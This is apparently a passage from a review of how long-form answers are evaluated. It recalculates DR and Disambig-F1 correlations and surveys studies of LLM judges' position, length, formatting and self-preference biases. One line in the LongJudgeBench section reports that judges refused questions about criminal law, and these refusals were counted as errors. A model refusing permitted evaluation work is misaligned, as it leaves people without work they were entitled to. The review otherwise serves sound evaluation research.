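| Disambig-F1 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 94.4 | 92.9 |
| DR | 97.7 | 92.7 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

DR had the highest correlation with overall impression. Stelmakh and colleagues noted that its lead over Disambig-F1 was not statistically significant, but took it as a hint that combining the two measures is worthwhile.

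### The same study, recalculated

The figures in this subsection are new calculations from the published tables, not results reported by Stelmakh and colleagues. Recalculating the original correlation from those tables gives 0.953, which matches the reported value apart from rounding.

That correlation is calculated from six points, one for each source (n = 6), and its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99. The standard method for calculating this interval converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), and converts the ends of the interval back to r. It assumes that the six sources are a random sample of the systems DR might have to score, but the researchers picked them to cover a wide range.

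Measures that use only the order give lower values.

| Metric | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 12 of 15 |
| Disambig-F1 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 12 of 15 |
| DR | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 13 of 15 |

DR therefore ranks just one more pair of systems correctly than Disambig-F1 does. Both of DR's mistakes involve T5 with five passages. DR ranks it above the other two retrieval-based systems (the JPR passage and T5 with one passage), but the raters ranked it below them. Across these three systems, the Pearson correlation between DR and overall impression is −0.55.

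This doesn't show that DR prefers worse answers, because three data points can produce almost any correlation by chance and the raters barely separated these systems. The highest and lowest scores, 41.1% and 36.7%, differ by two points out of a possible 45, and each has a standard error of about seven percentage points. It does show that the near-perfect match came from the wide spread in quality among the six sources. The study provides almost no evidence about whether DR can rank similar systems, which is what developers mostly used it for.

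Even a program that scored every human source 1 and every machine 0, without reading the answers, would have a correlation of 0.947 with overall impression, slightly below DR's and above Disambig-F1's.

The reported correlations with fluency are even harder to take at face value. The formula for Disambig-F1 doesn't include style, yet its correlation with rated fluency was 94.4, against 76.4 for ROUGE-L, the half of DR meant to measure fluency. This happened because the sources that included more of the facts mostly also read better. The raters' own count of answered questions correlates with their fluency scores at 0.96. When good qualities go together like this, a metric for one will also correlate with ratings of the others, so a high correlation can't show what the metric measures.

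Papakostas and Papadopoulou repeated the human comparison on a small scale in 2023, with two assessors judging six pairs of systems on ASQA. In four pairs, the assessors preferred the system with the higher DR. In the other two, where DR differed by 0.8 and 0.4, they had no overall preference. Papakostas and Papadopoulou conclude that human impressions are in line with the metrics. The direction of the preferences fits, but the size of the DR gap seems to be a poor guide to their strength. One version of the BART-large language model won 61% of comparisons with a system 3.8 DR points below it, and another version won 61% against a system only 0.2 points below.

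### The 2025 retest

Xian and colleagues collected answers to 50 ASQA questions from seven language models, including GPT-3.5, three Llama models and Mistral 7B. After they removed refusals and other invalid answers, 343 remained. Raters scored each answer for correctness (freedom from factual errors) and informativeness (enough relevant detail without padding).

The study tested ROUGE-L, exact match and Disambig-F1, but not DR itself. Exact match, which Stelmakh and colleagues called STR-EM, is the share of short answers that appear word for word in the generated answer. The study also tested GPT-4o as an LLM judge, with both ordinary and more detailed, "fine-grained" instructions. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100. The first two columns show the models for which each metric did worst and best, and the third gives a simple mean of the seven models'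 values, calculated from the published rows.

| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Mean of seven | Row labelled "Average" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −2.4 | 53.3 | 17.8 | 11.4 |
| Exact match | 10.4 | 57.0 | 42.9 | 41.4 |
| Disambig-F1 | −8.9 | 59.1 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o judge | 29.1 | 56.6 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o judge, fine-grained | 22.9 | 72.1 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

The row that Xian and colleagues label "Average" isn't the average of the rows above it. For ROUGE-L, those rows average 17.8, but the printed value is 11.4. On another of their collections, one judge has an "Average" of 83.0, which is higher than its highest single value, 74.9. The row is almost certainly a correlation pooled over all the answers, since the text describes correlations "across the entire dataset". The headline figures of 11.4, 41.4 and 23.0 are therefore pooled answer-level correlations.

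With about 49 answers per model, the values for single models are very uncertain, and some of the wide range for ROUGE-L and Disambig-F1 must be due to chance. The pooled figures are more certain, and if the 343 answers were independent, each figure would be accurate to within roughly 10 points either way. On that assumption, exact match is probably better than Disambig-F1, and the fine-grained judge is clearly better than both components of DR.

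DR uses Disambig-F1 as the more principled measure, but on these newer answers exact match, a simple string search, followed human ratings more closely. A likely reason is that the reading model makes mistakes, which may average out over all of a system's answers but fully affect the score of a single answer.

### Other questions, length and style

Xian and colleagues also ran the same comparison on ANTIQUE, which has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, and WikiEval, which has factual questions based on recently edited Wikipedia pages. Disambig-F1 needs a list of specific questions, so they could use it only on ASQA. The table below gives pooled Spearman correlations. It includes BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words to compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference.

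| | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated answers | 343 | 1,386 | 350 |
| ROUGE-L | 11.4 | −7.9 | 55.8 |
| BERTScore | 16.2 | −24.4 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o judge, fine-grained | 55.0 | 85.2 | 49.0 |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L did slightly better than the judge. Xian and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's closed factual questions, which leave less room for good answers that differ from the reference. ROUGE-L therefore seems to work when the reference is close to the only good answer, which is rarely true of questions that call for a paragraph-length answer.

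The ANTIQUE figures also show that averaging won't reliably improve a metric's agreement with human raters. BERTScore's correlations for single models ranged from −9.8 to 25.9, but the correlation fell to −24.4 when the models were pooled. The most likely explanation is that BERTScore tended to give higher scores to the models that people rated lower. If so, a system-level correlation on ANTIQUE would also be negative.

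Length is one possible cause. Xian and colleagues sorted the answers into five equal groups by length and found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer. Modern chat models vary a good deal in how much they write, and a model that gives fuller answers would score lower on both metrics even if readers preferred its answers. By contrast, LLM judges' scores on ANTIQUE rose with length, and did so more than human scores.

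Xian and colleagues also measured how rare the words in each answer were. On ANTIQUE and WikiEval, human ratings showed no clear relation to word rarity, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore depended on it strongly. In the fine-grained setting, GPT-4o tended to favour answers with rarer words.

### Why the agreement fell

The most obvious difference between 2022 and 2025 is that Stelmakh and colleagues correlated six averages, while Xian and colleagues correlated 343 single answers. The same change lowered a correlation from 0.887 to 0.328 in *The Great Nugget Recall* and reduced ROUGE-L's agreement by nearly half in *CUS-QA*. A large drop was therefore to be expected even if DR's two components had worked as well in 2025 as in 2022.

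The level probably doesn't explain everything, though. A pooled correlation reflects differences between models as well as differences among one model's answers. If the seven models had differed much and ROUGE-L had ranked them well, its pooled correlation should have been higher than its mean correlation within single models, but it was lower (11.4 against 17.8). For Disambig-F1 the two were equal. Either the models were too similar for their differences to raise the pooled correlation, or the metrics didn't rank them well.

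The choice of systems could account for both. The 2022 comparison ranged from a T5 model that answered fewer than one in ten specific questions to trained people who could see the list of answers. The 2025 comparison had no human answers and no system as weak as T5 answering from memory. A GPT-4o judge gave these seven models average ratings between 3.0 and 4.9 on ASQA, compared with 8.7 for Claude 3.5. The style of the answers also changed. Most of the 2022 systems were trained on thousands of ASQA references and wrote answers of about the same length. The newer models were given at most eight examples, so ROUGE-L penalised more differences in length and phrasing, many of them harmless.

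Raters also answered different questions. Overall impression covers everything a reader might notice, including fluency and length. Correctness and informativeness are narrower, and ROUGE-L was not meant to measure either in DR, so its low correlation with them is partly irrelevant. Disambig-F1's low correlation is harder to excuse because it was designed to measure fact recall, which is close to informativeness, although it mostly overlooks the false statements that also affect correctness. Inconsistency among raters lowers every metric's correlation, but it can't be the main cause, because the fine-grained judge reached 55.0 against the same ratings.

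The change from Pearson to Spearman probably matters least. On the 2022 data, it lowers DR's correlation only from 0.95 to 0.83.

DR might have agreed better with human ratings in 2025 than either of its halves did, since a combination of two weak measures can be stronger than both. But if the halves were uncorrelated with each other, and their correlations with the ratings were Pearson correlations, the best weighted sum would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.26.

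Calculating DR for each of the seven models and comparing the averages with the human ones could separate these explanations, though seven data points would again leave a wide margin of error. A more useful test would use many systems of similar quality, with enough human comparisons between close pairs to establish which is better. Until someone runs one, DR's 95.2 is good evidence that the score can distinguish human-written answers from a weak T5 model's, but it does very little to show that a two-point gain on a leaderboard means better answers.

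## Language models as judges of whole answers

In Xian and colleagues' retest, a GPT-4o judge with detailed instructions followed human ratings more closely than either half of the DR score did. An LLM judge processes the whole answer, so it can give credit for a good paraphrase or detect that the last paragraph contradicts the first. But features that shouldn't matter, such as which of two answers comes first, can change its verdict.

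### How to run a judge

The prompt contains the question, the answer or answers to judge, instructions, and the form the verdict should take. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three formats, in which the judge scores one answer at a time, chooses the better of two, or ranks several. When there are many systems, scoring takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. With 20 systems, it takes 20 calls per question instead of 190.

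The prompt can also include a reference answer, a checklist of criteria, or both. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) give the judge a question, a reference and two answers, and ask which answer is closer to the reference in content. The judge writes a brief analysis and ends with a fixed sentence that names the better answer or calls the two equal. A program reads the verdict from that sentence, so a judge that words its conclusion differently can lose credit.

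Developers often run each pairwise comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the same answer wins both times, they keep the verdict, and otherwise they record a tie.

Evaluators can also repeat an identical prompt and average the scores. How much the scores vary depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Averaging reduces this variation but not consistent mistakes.

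Combining different judges should help more, provided they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. By the standard formula, n judges whose errors correlate at r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the calculation ignored the shared errors.

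### One verdict or several

If the judge is prompted only to pick the better answer, its verdict doesn't show how it weighed facts against style. Suppose one answer about car engines is plain and correct, and another is well organised but includes the false claim that the spark plug ignites the exhaust. A verdict for the second could mean that the judge missed the error, or that it detected the error but gave more weight to organisation.

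Separate verdicts help to tell these cases apart. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, make the judge choose between two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins at least three of the five wins overall. The weights are visible but equal, so an answer can lose on accuracy and still win four to one. A threshold for accuracy would prevent that.

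Asking judges for separate scores while letting them decide the overall verdict freely has less effect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five judges score each answer on five criteria but let them choose the winner freely. Agreement with human preferences changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points compared with a plain prompt.

### LFQA-E: judging paragraphs against a reference

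LFQA-E contains 7,323 comparisons between answers to 1,618 questions. The English questions come from the ELI5 forum and the Chinese ones from exam papers. Each reference answer is either the top-ranked forum answer or the exam's model answer, and Fan, Ling and colleagues kept it only if two experts both accepted it.

The comparisons were deliberately difficult, with human answers chosen for their similar votes or exam marks. The machine answers came from Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, two older models of similar strength, because annotators would have struggled to tell stronger models' answers apart. GPT-4o cleaned up and expanded the human answers, which probably removed some differences in style.

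Annotators listed the key information in the reference, checked which answer contained more of it, and chose a winner or declared a tie. They considered only factuality and completeness, since nearly all the answers were fluent. Each comparison took about seven minutes. Three other people, all with doctorates, later did the same task to provide a human baseline.

| Method | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy | Average |
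|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o with G-Eval | 68.0% | 55.2% | 61.6% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Pick the longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

(The average counts both languages equally, although five-sixths of the comparisons are in English.)

GPT-5 scores about 10 points higher than ROUGE and 17 points lower than people. Fan, Ling and colleagues also tested it on the older expert comparisons by Xu and colleagues, where it matched the experts 68.9% of the time. Always picking the longer answer had matched them 68% of the time, so the older comparisons give little reason to prefer GPT-5 to a word count.

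The model judges rarely recognised ties. When people rated two answers as equal, the best judge, GPT-4o, agreed only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. Excluding tied pairs raises its average accuracy from 57.5% to 63.9%, so ties explain only part of its disagreement with human raters.

Missed ties may also explain why Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of human preferences on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot replies, but had a kappa of only 0.51. The percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but correcting 84.9% for chance would give a kappa of 0.77 if all three verdicts were equally common.

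Most of the judges' errors on LFQA-E were failures to pick out the key points or to penalise irrelevant and incorrect details. Self-contradiction and badly formatted verdicts were less common. In one case, GPT-4o compared two answers about how police track down a fugitive and marked one down for mentioning credit cards. The stated reason was that this method is ineffective according to the reference, but the reference doesn't mention credit cards.

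Judges also agreed little with one another. On the English questions, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had a kappa of 0.06. Ignoring ties, two judges that are right 62% and 64% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would have about the same kappa. GPT-4o and o1-mini had a kappa of 0.43 with nearly the same accuracy, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Adding Qwen to GPT-4o would therefore improve a panel more than adding o1-mini, even though GPT-4o and o1-mini agree more often.

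A prompt change and training together made small judges considerably more accurate. Fan, Ling and colleagues first added a prompt that told the model to mark its verdict clearly. Accuracy on the English comparisons rose from 53.3% to 60.6% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 49.6% to 59.7% for one with 3 billion. They then used test-time reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model for matching the majority of its own attempts and so needs no human labels. This raised accuracy to 68.6% and 66.5%, but they trained on LFQA-E's own English questions, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

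Like claim recall, LFQA-E's rules favour answers that match the reference over good answers that differ from it. The answers came from people and older models, so the results are weak evidence of how well judges can distinguish between two strong current models.

### LongJudgeBench: texts of several thousand words

Chen, Dong and colleagues built LongJudgeBench from texts that average about 9,250 tokens. It covers research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning, all with expert verdicts. They tested eight judges with four kinds of prompt. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4% accuracy, and the mean over all 32 combinations was 56.4%.

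The table gives the average accuracy of the eight judges on each task, partly calculated from the published results.

| Task | No help | Checklist | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Research reports, original layout | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Surveys: structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Surveys: content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
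| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Reasoning: is the final answer right? | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| Medical reviews: insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

(Accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because on most tasks a judge must also get ties right.)

References help most when the task is to check a final answer, which mainly requires comparing it with the correct one. References raise average accuracy by only about two points across the other tasks that have them, and they lower it for survey content and medical reviews. Checklists help with research reports and survey structure but also hurt on survey content and medical reviews.

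A judge can do worse with both a checklist and a reference than with a checklist alone. On survey structure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 41.9% with neither, 71.5% with a checklist and 15.5% with both. Some of that drop may be a technical failure. The judge ranks four surveys at once, totalling about 115,000 tokens, and Chen, Dong and colleagues count a prompt that exceeds the model's limit as an error. They also count refusals as errors, and these occurred mainly with questions about criminal law.

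When Chen, Dong and colleagues sorted each task's texts by length, four of the stronger judges were less accurate on longer surveys, reasoning chains and reports in their original layout. Their accuracy didn't fall with length on creative writing, and some judged the longer pieces more accurately, so length alone doesn't explain the low scores.

A long text can also look thorough without answering the question. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was a report of about 12,000 tokens on simulation software, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

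### The order of the answers

Flip rate and position bias are two easily confused measures of order effects. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which reversing the order of the answers reverses the verdict. Position bias is a net preference for one position, usually given as the difference between the first answer's share of wins and 50%. If a judge always picks the first answer on 20 pairs out of 100, always picks the second on another 20, and is unaffected by order on the rest, its flip rate is 40% but its position bias is zero.

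Flip rates can be high for long texts. On LongJudgeBench's creative writing, they ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On its medical reviews, GPT-5.2 flipped on 55.6% of pairs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates of 24% to 53% when four judges had to choose between summaries. On the shorter replies in MT-Bench, the median flip rate for 16 judges was 9%.

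Norman and colleagues measured the position bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.2 percentage points), GPT-5.4 (8.3) and the small model Qwen 3 8B (19.2). These figures don't transfer well to other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the model strongly favoured the second text when comparing summaries. Of its 908 verdicts that depended on the order, 794 consistently went to the second text and only one to the first.

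Soumik considers position bias negligible in current judges, but tested this with pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that the judges in its control test called every identical pair a tie, but that the order of the answers affected their verdicts when one answer displayed what looked like citations.

Even a judge that scores one answer at a time can be sensitive to the order of the options in its scoring guide. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied this order in a five-point guide and found that GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option too often, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often.

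### Length and formatting

To test whether judges prefer longer answers, Soumik paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. To test whether judges prefer formatted answers, Soumik paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. Each score in the table is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer or formatted version, minus the share on which it chose the other.

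| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The gap is large for most of the models, which suggests that easier reading alone may not explain their preference for markdown. But two people are too few to settle how readers feel about bullet points.

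Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length never exceeded 0.011. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.0025, which is hard to reconcile with Soumik's +0.40. In ordinary replies the longer answer often contains more, so even an unbiased judge should usually show some correlation. Near-zero values for every judge may mean that the measure isn't sensitive enough. Jahan and colleagues found that when GPT-4o disagreed with people about long-form answers, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times.

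### A model's own writing

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Yang and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones by others, with each pair shown in both orders.

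Yang and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders with how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair. For Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, the rates were 74.1% and 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite tendency, at −22.9 points. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three were close to neutral, and stronger models were not reliably fairer.

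The comparison figure corrects for less than Yang and colleagues intend. It includes every pair twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so it equals half the share of firm verdicts whatever style the judge prefers. It therefore adjusts only for how often the judge is undecided. A judge that prefers bullet points and writes in them would seem to favour its own answers, even if it rated the same style just as highly in another model's answer.

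The pairs may not all be equal in quality. Three experts grouped answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification of pairs in 79.8% of deliberately hard cases.

### Which remedies work

Soumik compared several remedies on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The table shows how often each judge's verdict, including ties, matched the human one. "Reasoning" means the prompt requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The last column combines reasoning, a checklist and an order swap.

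| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The combination clearly helped three judges and made little difference to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, ended up ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

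Judging each pair in both orders can also lower accuracy. Soumik repeated the test on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has attractive but distracting features. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, because a pair counted as a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts, and a tie is never the right answer on LLMBar. Developers who want to rank systems may do better to count such a pair as half a win for each side than to treat it as evidence that the answers are equally good.

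Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, so most of the preference remained. No remedy reduced the preference for length across all the judges. Soumik recommends either giving all answers the same formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. The first seems safer, since it doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction.

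Yang and colleagues tested their five separate choices on four models that strongly favoured their own answers. This self-preference bias fell by 31.5% on average, but by 69.9% for LongCat, so the average reduction for the other three must have been much smaller. Asking for an explanation before a single overall verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

Varying the order of the options in a scoring guide and averaging the scores is also worthwhile only for some judges. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, the method detectably improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 cases, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias.

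### Consistent and still wrong

A judge can be consistent from one run to the next and still be biased by the order of the answers. One that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this in two judges. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that it repeats every verdict, and the largest position bias of the 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-largest bias, 12.5 points.

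*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared repeated scores with human ratings. Llama-3-8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of answers, but its scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.275. Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent (92.3%) but agreed slightly better with people (0.340). Both judges are small, and the answers came from a very weak model and averaged only 130 characters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges of long answers.

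Agreement with people isn't conclusive either. Chen, Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench using only surface features of the two answers. Most of the scores in Soumik's table are close to that figure, although the two studies may have treated ties differently. A judge could therefore do fairly well on MT-Bench without checking whether anything in the answers is true.

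### Newer judges

Newer models are much better judges than older ones when one answer is objectively correct. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding problems, Norman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, all three scored between 0.45 and 0.49. JudgeBench answers average 446 tokens, or a few paragraphs, but many are solutions to problems, which are easier to mark right or wrong than an explanation of how an engine works. GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use, because Norman and colleagues switched off its built-in reasoning.

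Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The judges compared 600 answers to difficult exam questions with the verified solutions and were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is probably too high. For 553 of the answers, they counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and prompt agreed on it, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct.

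They also measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, although accuracy barely changed. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore make different errors, one mostly accepting wrong answers and the other mostly rejecting correct ones. Neither LFQA-E nor LongJudgeBench included these three models, so the exam results are only indirect evidence of how well the models judge long explanations.
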